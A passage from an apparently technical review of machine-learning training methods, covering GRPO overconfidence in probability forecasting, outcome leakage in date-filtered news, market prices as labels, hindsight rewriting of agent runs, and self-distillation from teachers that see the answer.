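where $r(f,1)$ and $r(f,0)$ are the rewards if the event does and doesn't happen, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and spread of the group's rewards in each case. Once most forecasts are above 50%, the rewards differ little when the event happens and a lot when it doesn't. Dividing by $\sigma_0$ therefore shrinks the penalty for overconfidence. As the forecasts become bolder, the penalty shrinks further, so the error feeds itself.

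Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 simulated questions in 20 categories, where each category had its own probability of a yes. The model could state any whole percentage from 1 to 99. After training with GRPO, it predicted 1% for every category with a true probability below half and 99% for every category above half.

They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on real biological experiments. The model had to predict whether reducing the activity of one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity in a cell. The comparison included PPO, which subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward, and RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other attempts.

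| Method | Calibration error, simulated | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy here measures only whether the forecast was on the right side of 50%, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the problem.

The good calibration on genes would not carry over to an ordinary experiment. Strong effects are rare in these experiments, but Bereket and Leskovec selected equal numbers of strong and weak ones, so a model calibrated on their selection would greatly overestimate how often strong effects occur.

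Removing the division also reduces stability somewhat. In the follow-up by Turtel and colleagues, 39.3% of the forecasts from standard GRPO were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, that share fell to 7.9%, but the model sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence or wrote fragments. In a larger run, penalties for gibberish, foreign-language passages and missing explanations reduced these problems but did not eliminate them.

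### Choosing among proper scoring rules

All strictly proper scoring rules have their optimum at the true probability. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B separately with five of these rules in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They used 7,076 questions based on news events and GRPO without the division.

The rules differ in how much they care about errors in different parts of the scale. If the true probability is $p$, the expected penalty at a forecast $f$ changes at the rate

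$$(f-p)\,w(f)$$

where $w$ is a positive weight that depends on the rule. The rate is zero at $f=p$ for all of them, which makes them proper. For the Brier score, $w$ is constant. For the logarithmic score it is $1/(f(1-f))$, which is about 25 times as large at 99% as at 50%. The spherical score, $f/\sqrt{f^2+(1-f)^2}$ when the event happens, gives somewhat more weight to the middle.

The other two rules take their weights from the beta family, where $w(f)$ is proportional to $f^{a-1}(1-f)^{b-1}$. Beta(2,8) peaks at 12.5%, which suits questions where most answers are no. Beta(8,8) peaks at 50%, where its weight is about 1,300 times its weight at 90%.

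The test had 965 later questions, with five forecasts for each. The last column, AUC, is the chance that the model gives a higher forecast to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't.

| Training reward | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | −0.513 | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | −0.519 | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
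| Spherical | −0.527 | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.522 | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.554 | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | −0.559 | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

For comparison, 28.5% of the events happened, so a forecaster who always said 28.5% would have a Brier score of 0.204.

Every rule improved the Brier score, but Beta(8,8) left calibration almost as poor as before. The reason may be its weights. Under them, correcting a forecast from 99% to 90% adds so little reward that the model may never learn to do it in a short training run, even though the rule is strictly proper. Each rule had only one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

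Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier runs three times each. The Brier reward no longer had a higher AUC. The logarithmic reward had the lower average calibration error, 0.043 against 0.066, but one of its three runs had an error of 0.063. A statistical breakdown of the errors suggested that Brier training drew more relevant information from the evidence, while logarithmic training gave forecasts with less bias and less random variation. Averaging several forecasts reduces random variation, so a developer who plans to do that could reasonably prefer the Brier reward.

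The logarithmic score's penalty has no upper limit, so a single forecast of nearly 0% for an event that happens could dominate a training step. Turtel and colleagues therefore treated forecasts below 0.1% as 0.1% and forecasts above 99.9% as 99.9%. This keeps training stable but removes the extra penalty for forecasts beyond those limits.

### News that contains the answer

No scoring rule helps if the model's prompt reveals the outcome. The February paper describes its news as collected "14 days prior to question resolution". This could mean the articles stop two weeks before the result or come from the final two weeks. In the second case, some might report the result or make it obvious.

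The untrained and random-label models received the same news, so a leak alone can't explain why outcome labels did better. But a leak would change what a model learns from those labels. When an article reveals the outcome, the preferred response is the one that relies most on the article. A model trained on such pairs could learn to treat the latest news as decisive, and then be overconfident on live questions, where no article can report the outcome yet.

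Even the first reading can leak the outcome, because a question can resolve before its deadline. Suppose a question asks whether a company will file for an IPO by the end of December, and the company files on October 10. Counting back two weeks from the resolution puts the last news in late September, a date nobody could have chosen without knowing when the company would file. The models saw both the current date and the closing date, so they could learn that a long gap between them often means the answer is yes.

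Filtering a search engine by date doesn't reliably remove later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched for evidence on 393 resolved questions and told Google to return only pages from before each question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page revealed the answer. The figure for DuckDuckGo was 55%.

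Some pages had changed since their publication date. A search about North Korean missile tests, limited to 2021, returned a database from 2017 that its editors had kept updating through 2023. The text of a 2016 article on the same subject contained no later information, but its list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. Other pages showed a false date or revealed the outcome by leaving something out. For example, a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without listing a war, which implied that none had happened by then.

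El Lahib and colleagues then had a language model forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned a page with the answer. With only clean pages, the model's Brier score was 0.242, no better than with no pages. With the pages that leaked strongly, about five per question, the score was 0.108. The February experiment used a news service instead of a general search engine, so its rate of leakage may be quite different.

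The choice of questions can also leak answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a developer building a data set from resolved questions in 2025 can include this one only because the answer is no. In one existing data set, at least 3.8% of questions had resolved early in this way, and in another, at least 10% were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved. The follow-up by Turtel and colleagues tested only on questions whose original deadline had passed. It also drew each forecast date at random between the question's opening and scheduled close, and used another model to flag news that revealed later events.

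Paleka and colleagues point out that even with clean news, many questions depend on the same event. If half of a benchmark's questions depend on one election, a forecaster can bet everything on one candidate and have an even chance of an excellent score. The February training questions resolved between July and mid-December 2024, a period that includes a US presidential election. Thousands of pairs can therefore contain much less independent evidence than the same number of pairs about unrelated events, and bad luck in one large event doesn't average out within the data set.

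### Hiding the future until the forecast is made

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) choose a cutoff date for each question. Both the question and the information shown to the model come only from articles published by that date. A second language model, which they don't train, reads later news and determines whether the event happened. It isn't given the forecast, so it can't be influenced by the reasoning or favour one answer over another. The outcome affects training only through the logarithmic score.

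They trained Qwen3-32B on 5,120 such questions, using GRPO without the division. On 293 separate questions written by people for Metaculus, the model's Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. Qwen3-235B, which is seven times as large but didn't receive this training, scored 0.211 and 0.191. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the original 32B model hardly helped, so the trained model's improvement didn't come from reducing random variation.

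The method depends on the publishers' dates. Turtel and colleagues exclude articles with missing or ambiguous dates, but an article edited after publication can still carry its original date. They also separate training questions from test questions by forecast date. A training question asked on January 30 about an event several weeks away could resolve after the test questions begin on February 1. Training on its outcome would then give the model information about the test period.

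A live system avoids this kind of leak by making the forecast before the outcome exists. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) selects about 500 questions each evening that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The model searches the web and makes a forecast, and the system stores the whole trajectory. The next evening it looks up the results, adds the rewards and trains the model. Three open models improved in accuracy and calibration over successive rounds.

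This also trains the model to search, which a fixed set of articles can't do. The main drawback is the wait for results. Next-day questions give fast feedback, but a developer who wants a model to forecast events a year away would have to wait a year for each reward. *FutureWorld* also leaves out questions whose results its program can't find in time. If surprising results take longer to appear, the data will contain too few of them.

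### Market prices as labels

Another way to deal with chance is to replace the outcome with an estimate of the probability. If a prediction market prices an event at 60 cents on the dollar, a developer can use 60% as the target. This would also fix the ranking by distance, because a forecast of 60% would always be closer to the label than a forecast of 100%. It requires less data too, since estimating a 60% chance to within a standard error of five percentage points takes about 96 outcomes from similar questions, while a well-informed price gives the estimate at once.

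In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) first tested the idea on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. One model trained on the true answers. For a second, Levy treated each answer as a percentage chance and replaced it with a random 0 or 100, as if an event with that chance had or hadn't happened. A third got a reward only for using the right format. After 512 problems, the first model gave the original answer about 75% of the time, the second 65% and the third 67.5%. Training on outcomes usually worked less well than training with no information about the answers.

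That comparison probably understates how well training on outcomes works. Levy used standard GRPO with the division, and added a note in October 2026 saying that this weakens the outcome-based results. Bereket and Leskovec found the division harmful on data like the random labels, so the test doesn't show how well training on outcomes would work without it. But overconfidence isn't the whole explanation, because when Levy trained models on real outcomes and let them consult old versions of Wikipedia, they ended up predicting 50% for every question.

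For the main experiment, Levy trained small Qwen models to match the current prices of the 512 most-traded Polymarket questions, using a short news summary as evidence. The score is the average logarithmic score the model would be expected to get if the market's probabilities were correct, so higher is better.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | −1.66 | −0.42 |
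| Qwen 3B | −0.98 | −0.31 |
| Qwen 7B | −1.00 | −0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.62 | – |

All three small models' forecasts ended up closer to market prices than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that had no such training. This shows that the small models learned to predict prices. Levy didn't score these forecasts against outcomes, so the result doesn't show whether the models also became better at predicting events.

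A price label can also leak, since any article that quotes the price contains the answer. Levy found an exact or nearly exact price in eight of 1,024 summaries. Four of those eight were in the set used for these results, too few to change a difference between two models by more than 0.04. The training and test questions also came from the same period. Levy regrets that choice, but in Levy's later experience it makes little difference.

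A more basic problem is that a model trained to copy market prices also learns the market's mistakes. In the follow-up by Turtel and colleagues, Polymarket's prices had a Brier score of 0.151 on 1,265 questions, much better than the 0.190 of their best model. Yet simulated bets by that model, which had been trained on outcomes, earned about 10%. Most of the profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. The model had learned something that the prices did not reflect, and training it to copy them would have penalised it for using that knowledge.

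Prices look most useful as labels when traders react to news faster than models do. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with markets on 1,367 events and found that the models were slower to combine new information as resolution approached. A late price may therefore reflect facts that are missing from the model's summary. In one of Levy's examples, the summary wrongly concluded that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had been broken in the sense the question required. The trained model gave a probability of 100%, while the market price was below 1%. The model could not have worked out the correct label from the evidence in its prompt.

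## Reflecting on a failure and rewriting what the agent should have done

A model that corrects an agent's actions can also rely on facts that the agent didn't have. In the methods below, a language model, here called the rewriter, reads a finished run and writes a lesson, a better step or a whole improved run. The developer then trains the agent on this correction or adds it to the agent's prompt. A correction gives more guidance than a pass or fail label because it includes what the agent should have done instead. But the rewriter has access to the outcome of the run and often the reason for it.

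### A boat in an unseen current

Suppose a boat can steer straight, 10 degrees left or 10 degrees right. A current that the boat can't detect pushes it 10 degrees to the left or right with equal chance. The squared errors are:

| | Current pushes left | Current pushes right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer straight | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Steer left | 400 | 0 | 200 |
| Steer right | 0 | 400 | 200 |

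Steering straight always misses by 10 degrees. A correction either hits the target exactly or misses by 20 degrees, so its average squared error is twice as large. If the goal is to keep this average low, the boat should steer straight.

A rewriter who reads the record of a straight run can see which way the boat drifted. If it drifted left, the rewriter says that it should have steered right, which is true of that run. The preference pair then ranks steering right, with an error of 0, above steering straight, with an error of 100. If the boat drifted right, steering left wins in the same way, so steering straight loses every pair.

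So DPO moves probability from steering straight to the two corrections. The boat still can't detect the current, so it guesses which correction to make, and its expected squared error rises from 100 to 200. Training the boat to imitate the corrections has the same effect, because the boat steers left in half of the examples, right in the other half and straight in none.

More data doesn't help, because steering straight is the rejected option in every pair. Extra pairs only bring left and right closer to an exact tie. Training could correct the mistake using runs in which the boat steered right while the current also pushed right, for an error of 400. The data contain no such runs, because the rewriter always chooses the correction that fits the current.

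The harm here comes from choosing the alternative action after seeing the current. Ranking by outcome would do no harm if the developer chose both actions beforehand. Steering right would then beat steering straight in half of the pairs and lose in the other half, so DPO would not change the odds between them. Labels that recorded the size of each error would favour steering straight.

The way the policy represents its actions also matters. A network that outputs the steering angle as a number and trains with squared error would average the corrections of −10 and +10 degrees and steer straight. A language model that chooses between the words "left" and "right" can't average them, so it learns to output each word half of the time.

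### How much the outcome adds

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) measures what a planner gains from seeing the outcome, and its opening example is also a boat in a hidden current. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen after an action. Before the boat moves, the best it can do is predict the average over all possible currents. Afterwards, the paper's method estimates what a different action would have done in the same current:

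$$\hat z(a')=z+\mu(a')-\mu(a)$$

Here $z$ is the observed result of action $a$, $a'$ is the alternative, and $\mu$ is the world model's average prediction for an action. In the example above, $\mu$ is 0 for steering straight and +10 for steering right. If a straight run ends at −10, the estimate for steering right is −10 + 10 − 0 = 0, which is a hit.

The planning test used five simulated systems, including a robot hand and an underwater vehicle. After one action, the planner received a goal that some other action would have reached under the same disturbance. The planner chose a command, and the simulator replayed the event with that command.

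| Planner | Success rate |
|---|---|
| World model, without the outcome | 9–25% |
| True dynamics, without the outcome | 14–23% |
| World model, with the outcome | 35–69% |
| True dynamics, with the disturbance itself | 100% |

The planner in the second row is given everything except the disturbance, yet a learned model given the outcome does much better. A policy trained to copy the best action in hindsight would therefore often copy choices that even a planner with perfect information about the dynamics couldn't have identified in advance.

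The gap somewhat overstates the value of the missing information, because the planner in the second row minimises the expected squared distance to the goal, while the test counts near-hits. In the boat example, this planner would steer straight and never hit the target, although guessing a correction would hit it half the time. *Counterfactual World Models* acknowledges that this planner's success rate isn't an upper limit.

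The paper recommends hindsight planning for retrying the same event, correcting a persistent fault and diagnosing a failure, but doesn't propose it for choosing actions under new disturbances. With two more attempts at the same event, the success rate rose to between 51% and 97%. Over three consecutive actions with a persistent fault, using the outcome raised the success rate from 4–25% to 11–51%. When each action met a new disturbance, the success rate changed by between −4 and +6 percentage points.

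### Claims about actions that nobody took

A rewriter who says that steering right would have worked makes a claim about an event that never happened. *Counterfactual World Models* proves that no amount of ordinary data can establish such claims without further assumptions. Suppose boats that steer straight end at −10 or +10 degrees equally often, and boats that steer right end at 0 or +20 degrees equally often. Steering right instead of straight might move every boat 10 degrees further right, or it might move boats from −10 to +20 and from +10 to 0. Each run shows the result of only one action, so the records can't distinguish these possibilities.

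Physics can often be used to work out what the agent should have done. If the rudder and the current act as separate forces over a short time, their effects nearly add, and the formula above is close to correct. The formula fails when a worn motor delivers only a fraction of each command, or when the outcome depends on a collision. A model that rewrites a web session or a conversation has no comparable laws to use, so it has to rely on its general knowledge.

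*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) tested how well general knowledge works. In ECHO, its framework for rewriting both goals and steps, the rewriter sees one finished run without a score. It lists goals it could work out how to reach, based on that run, and writes a short workflow for each. In one example, the agent failed to pick up a grey key but saw a grey star on the way, so ECHO wrote instructions for fetching the star. ECHO stores the workflows in the agent's memory without running them first.

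The main test was a grid world with four rooms and four objects. The agent received 16 requests in each layout, and the objects returned to the same places before every request. ECHO's average reward was 80% higher than an agent without memory and 42% higher than the next best method. In a second test, the agent answered questions by contacting simulated colleagues. ECHO used about 1.6 fewer messages per question than the agent without memory, but it was less accurate than Reflexion, which writes general lessons about each run.

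Hu and colleagues also gave the agent 40 of the grid-world workflows to follow, and it reached the goal with 34 of them. In four of the six failures the agent departed from the instructions, and in the other two the workflow contained an impossible step. So the rewriter was usually right about steps that nobody had tried, at least in this simple environment.

ECHO's hindsight is useful here because the hidden facts persist, so an agent that learns where the star is can use that knowledge on the next request. The method would be less reliable if the objects moved, partly because it keeps only the shorter of two workflows for the same goal. Suppose a mug is in one of ten cabinets, and its location is written on a note in the kitchen. Reading the note and opening the right cabinet takes two steps. A rewriter who has seen the mug in the fifth cabinet can write a one-step workflow, and ECHO would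 keep that one instead. If someone moves the mug at random and updates the note before each request, an agent that skips the note needs 5.5 steps on average to find it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a very short workflow could block better ones, but they found this to be very rare.

### Making a good run slightly worse

*PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses rewriting to find out which steps of a robot's run mattered. A preference between two runs of 100 steps doesn't identify the steps that made one of them better. PRIMT therefore gives a language model the preferred run as a list of states and actions and prompts it for a small change that would make the run worse. The model might add a short hesitation before the robot grasps a cube, then smooth two or three steps on either side. Without running the edited version in the simulator, PRIMT has a language model compare it with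 the original and keeps it only if the model prefers the original.

The pair then trains a reward model with the usual preference loss and an extra term:

$$\sum_{t\in E}\log\big(1+e^{\,r(s'_t)-r(s_t)}\big)+\sum_{t\notin E}\big(r(s_t)-r(s'_t)\big)^2$$

Here $E$ is the set of edited steps, $s_t$ and $s'_t$ are the states at step $t$ of the original and edited runs, and $r$ is the learned reward. The first sum gives the original run a higher reward at the edited steps, and the second keeps the rewards equal at all other steps.

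Wang and colleagues compared the learned rewards with the simulator's true rewards using $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match and negative if the match is worse than a constant guess. Three of the tasks show how much the extra term matters:

| Task | Full PRIMT | Edited runs without the extra term | No edited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| Stack cubes | 0.78 | −1.31 | −2.28 |
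| Open a door | 0.64 | −1.19 | 0.15 |

On two of these tasks, adding edited runs without the extra term made the match worse than using none.

In PRIMT's edited pairs, the winner is always a run from the data, so the rewriter can't invent an impossible success. The remaining risk is that the judge has no record of what the edit would have caused. For example, an added pause only wastes time if the cube is sitting still, but if the robot needs the pause to check whether the cube has stopped moving, labeling the paused version as worse teaches the robot to skip the check.

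### Running the alternative before explaining it

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) runs alternative actions before asking a model to write about them. At each step of an expert's run, the agent proposes a few other actions, and the environment returns the state each would lead to. The model sees the expert's action, the alternatives and all the resulting states, then explains why the expert's action is better. The agent is then trained to produce both the explanation and the expert's action, given only the state before the action.

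In an online shop, for example, the expert might click on a blue shirt for $15 while the agent suggests a red one for $30. The explanation is that the red shirt exceeds the customer's $20 budget. The agent can learn to make this comparison itself if both prices were visible before the click, but if the red shirt's price appeared only afterwards, the agent would learn to state a price it couldn't have known.

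Training on this self-reflection data worked better than imitating the expert for all three models on all eight benchmarks, by 0.6 to 15 points. The largest gains were in travel planning, where the agent must satisfy many constraints at once. Running the alternatives seems to matter. When the model explained the expert's actions without seeing any results, success in the online shop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%, while self-reflection raised it to 58.2%.

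Zhang and colleagues also tried DPO, with the expert's action as the winner and the agent's alternative as the loser. It reached 53.1% in the shop, but training collapsed within tens of steps. They suggest that preferences are a weaker training signal than the observed results. Training may also have collapsed because DPO tends to overfit when one side wins every pair, as the expert's action does here. Some losing actions may also have been good, since Zhang and colleagues note that larger sets of alternatives sometimes include other actions that lead to success.

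The expert's action is always the target, so a lucky alternative can't replace it, but luck can still affect the explanation. The prompt gives the model the state that followed the expert's action, labeled "Expected Outcome", and asks it to justify the action by that outcome. This is harmless when a web page always responds in the same way. But suppose an agent asks a customer for an order number and the customer also happens to mention a new address. An explanation that treats the address as expected would teach the agent to see chance outcomes as predictable, as people do in experiments on hindsight bias.

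### Training on the correction without the lesson

Ge, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Distillation*, use a method that closely resembles the boat example:

1. After a failure, or every few steps, the agent picks the step where the run went wrong and writes a lesson about it.
2. The program resets the environment and replays the original actions up to that step.
3. With the lesson in its prompt, the agent chooses a new action and continues from there.
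4. Training teaches the agent to choose the new action from the original history, without the lesson.

Removing the lesson from the training prompt teaches the agent to reason unprompted if the lesson contains only reasoning the agent could have done from what it saw. If the lesson includes information the agent couldn't see, removing it trains the agent to guess. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the agent has the information it needs because the board is visible and every move has a fixed result. Training there raised the model's success rate from 58.3% to 65.3% when the lesson was removed, and to 60.2% when it stayed in.

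The gains were more consistent when the agent had 128 attempts at each task and needed only one success. On programming contests, the largest Qwen model's success rate with 128 attempts rose from 37.0% to 47.9%, while its success rate on a single attempt fell from 20.5% to 17.1%. Ge and colleagues interpret the higher rate over many attempts as greater capability, since the model can now find more kinds of solution.

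That may be right, but guessing at hidden facts could produce the same pattern. A boat that steers left or right at random has a larger average error than one that steers straight. But with 128 attempts in the same current, it will almost certainly hit the target at least once. A developer who will use only one attempt should therefore check the single-attempt score too.

### Rerunning under fresh chance

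A developer can test a rewrite by running it, but the result depends on which conditions stay the same. If the developer reruns the boat with the correction in the same current, every rewrite succeeds, which confirms only that the rewriter was right about that event. To find out whether the boat should steer that way in future, the developer needs to sample a new current for each run.

In *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues, 2025), a language model relabels a failed run with a new task. The agent then attempts that task from the start, and a grader decides whether it passes. This turns about half of the failures into successes and raises the share of successful runs in the data from 50% to about 66%. The BREW method uses the runs to write a library of advice that the agent consults later, and doesn't change the model's weights.

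With this library, the agent's success rate rose from 53.3% to 61.7% on desktop computer tasks and from 44.3% to 48.5% on spreadsheet tasks. These gains come from the whole method, but Kirtania and colleagues report that relabeling helped on every benchmark. They note that the second run may differ from the first, which they value as a source of new behaviour to learn from.

The rerun can also correct for luck. If the agent in HER's random-jump example had to jump again for each relabeled goal, only 10% of the jumps would succeed, which is the true rate. This works only if the failed reruns stay in the data, because repeating each attempt until it passes brings the bias back.

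One rerun isn't enough for the boat. In a new current, steering right beats steering straight half the time, so win-or-lose labels would show a tie. The developer has to average the errors over several runs. With ten reruns, steering right has a lower average error than steering straight only if it misses at most twice, which happens 5.5% of the time. But if a rewriter proposes 20 equally bad corrections and each gets ten independent reruns, at least one will look better than steering straight about two-thirds of the time. The developer should therefore test the winner again on new runs.

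The original behaviour also needs reruns. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task half the time by chance. If a developer collects its failures, adds a useless lesson to the prompt and tries again, half of the new attempts will succeed. The lesson will seem to have fixed half the failures, even though the agent would have done equally well without it.

Fresh runs must also vary the facts that the agent can't see. If the kitchen is reset with the mug in the same cabinet, the language model's random choices can change, but the rewriter's privileged information stays valid. A better test would move the mug and update the note. Ge and colleagues warn that restoring an exact earlier state may be impractical in highly random environments. Fresh runs avoid that difficulty because they need only similar starting situations, though they still require a simulator or a task that the developer can repeat.

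When a rerun is impossible, the rewriter can leave the mistake in place and add a recovery. *Hindsight Planner* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) does this for simulated household tasks. In one example, an agent should wash a pan and put it on the dining table, but it leaves the tap running and puts the pan on the coffee machine. A language model keeps those steps and adds three more: turn off the tap, pick up the pan and put it on the table. The completed runs then serve as examples in the planner's prompt.

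Yang and colleagues argue that this also avoids the shift in task mix that goal relabeling causes. For the boat, the equivalent would be to steer straight, observe the drift and then steer back. That advice works in either current, because the drift is visible before the boat has to correct for it.

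## Teachers that have seen the answer

The rewriter in the boat example could see a current that the boat couldn't. In mathematics and coding, the privileged information is usually the correct answer, which the developer can show to the teacher, the model that produces the training signal. Unlike the current, a maths answer follows from the problem, so a strong enough student could work it out. But a teacher that has the answer doesn't need to search for it or check it, and a student that copies this teacher may stop searching and checking too.

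### Explaining an answer that is already known

An early method had a model justify answers it had failed to find. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, repeat four steps:

1. The model answers each question in a data set and writes out its reasoning.
2. For each question it got wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer marked in the prompt.
3. A program keeps the reasoning that ends in the correct answer and removes the mark from the prompt.
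4. The original model trains on these examples, and the trained model starts the next round.

Without the second step, the model would learn nothing from the questions it can't answer. On everyday-knowledge questions with five options, a six-billion-parameter model reached 72.5% accuracy with this step and 68.8% without it. When trained to give answers without reasoning, the model reached 60.0%. On school maths problems the second step made little difference (10.7% with it and 10.1% without), partly because it produced usable reasoning for only 0.5% of the questions.

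Checking the final answer is a weak test of reasoning when the prompt contains that answer. Some of the reasoning consisted only of the claims that the answer must have a certain property and that the marked option has it. Zelikman and colleagues leave open how to filter out bad reasoning. This weakness matters less in long addition, where a wrong step usually gives a wrong sum. One round of training with marked answers raised accuracy on two-digit sums from under 1% to 32%.

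### Scoring the student's own attempt

STaR trains on text that the model wrote with the answer in view, whereas on-policy self-distillation uses the answer only to score text that the student wrote without it. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), each student attempt is limited to 1,024 tokens. The teacher, a fixed copy of the original model, is given the problem, a reference solution and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way, but it only assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each position of the student's attempt. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

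The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the problem, $c$ the solution, $y$ the attempt, $y_{<t}$ the part of it before position $t$, and $T$ its length. The teacher has the original parameters $\theta_0$. With the teacher's distribution first, this is the forward KL divergence, $\sum_a q(a)\log(q(a)/p(a))$ for teacher probabilities $q$ and student probabilities $p$. It is large when the student gives little probability to a token that the teacher favours.

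Unlike GRPO, the method can therefore learn from a problem on which every attempt fails. But Zhao and colleagues found that the teacher and student often differed most on stylistic words rather than mathematical ones, so they cap how much any one token can contribute to the training signal.

### The best student copies an average

The student's input is the same whatever the teacher has read. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove what follows from this. Let $z$ be everything the student can see at some point, $R$ the hidden context, and $q_R$ the teacher's distribution when it has that context. Write $\bar q$ for the average of $q_R$ over all the contexts that are possible given $z$. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

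$$\mathbb{E}_R\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_R\,\|\,p)\big]=\mathbb{E}_R\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_R\,\|\,\bar q)\big]+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q\,\|\,p)$$

Only the second part depends on the student, and it is zero when $p=\bar q$, so the best student matches the teacher's average over the hidden contexts. More training or data cannot remove the first part, which is the mutual information between the teacher's token and the hidden context, meaning how much the token reveals about the context.

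Robotics researchers had already run into this problem when they trained robots to copy experts with better sensors. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, a 2020 paper, describes the student as learning the teacher's behavior averaged over the information the student can't see. It also reports that students did better when their teachers' view was closer to their own.

The theorem doesn't exactly cover self-distillation in practice, because it assumes a loss without the per-token cap that developers use. A reference solution also isn't random in the way a hidden current is, so Hossain and colleagues apply the result to the part of the solution the student can't yet work out.

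### Four doors and a map

Suppose a prize is equally likely to be behind any of four doors, and a map on the wall shows which one. The student can read the map before opening a door or open one immediately. The teacher already knows where the prize is, so it opens that door without reading the map.

Averaged over the four possible contexts, the teacher opens each door 25% of the time and never reads the map. A student that matches this average picks a door at random and finds the prize in 25% of attempts. Its remaining loss at the first choice is $\log 4$, about 1.39. A student that read the map would find the prize every time but have a higher loss.

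Training can also remove a useful behavior the student already has. If the student starts by reading the map in 90% of attempts and guesses in the rest, it succeeds 92.5% of the time. The teacher gives the first step of reading the map almost no probability, so training makes that step rarer until the student only guesses. After reading the map, the student chooses the same door as the teacher, but the loss compares the two models one token at a time and gives the earlier step no credit for that agreement. A reward for finding the prize would have the opposite effect, because attempts that use the map succeed four times as often as guesses.

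*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) has a similar example with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other treasure. The agent can listen for the tiger before choosing. The expert knows where the treasure is and never listens, so an agent that copies the expert opens a door at random. In a maze experiment in *IGDrivSim* (2024), an agent that copied a fully informed expert never learned to explore. *RAIL* (2026) also tested students that got the same observations as their teachers. All four imitation methods that had failed when the observations differed now matched their teachers or came close.

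Reversing the KL divergence would change the result for the doors. Suppose a more realistic teacher gives 98.7% probability to the right door, 1% to the map and 0.1% to each wrong door. Under forward KL, the best student reads the map 1% of the time. Under reverse KL, which puts the student's distribution first, the best student's probabilities are proportional to the geometric mean of the teacher's across contexts. This student reads the map about 31% of the time and guesses a door the rest of the time. It reads the map more often because reverse KL penalises any action to which the teacher gives very low probability in some contexts, and each door is wrong in three contexts out of four.

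### Finishing a failed attempt

A maths solution is a less extreme secret than the door, so the size of the gap has to come from experiments. Hossain and colleagues took attempts that Qwen3 models had written early in training, cut them off at between 10% and 90% of their length, and had the original model finish them with different information in its prompt. The table shows how often it reached the correct answer:

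| Extra information | Failed attempts, 1.7B | Failed attempts, 4B | Successful attempts, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 50% | 95% |
| Unrelated solution | 32% | 37% | 91% |
| Final answer only | 61% | 59% | 98% |
| Full solution | 77% | 67% | 99% |

Seeing the solution helps the teacher a lot on attempts that went wrong and very little on those that were going well. About 70% of training attempts never reached a correct answer, mostly because they hit the length limit, so most of the training signal comes from attempts where the teacher relies on a solution the student doesn't have. The larger model needs the solution less, which may be why the benefit of self-distillation shrank with size, from 3.05 percentage points at 1.7 billion parameters to 1.98 at 4 billion and 0.14 at 8 billion.

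A model that has the answer can reach it without fixing the student's error, so Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, counted a recovery only if two AI judges confirmed that the continuation had fixed or abandoned the error. Access to the solution still raised the recovery rate from 48.5% to 74.5% for the 1.7B model and from 63% to 88.5% for the 8B model. But when asked whether an attempt was correct so far, the teacher flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the attempts that contained an error. It seems to solve the problem again without locating the student's mistake.

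They then tested whether the teacher's probabilities pointed towards better continuations. At about 150 points just after a confirmed error, they compared the branch the student preferred with the branch the teacher preferred, and completed each one four times:

| Model | Student's choice | Teacher's choice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
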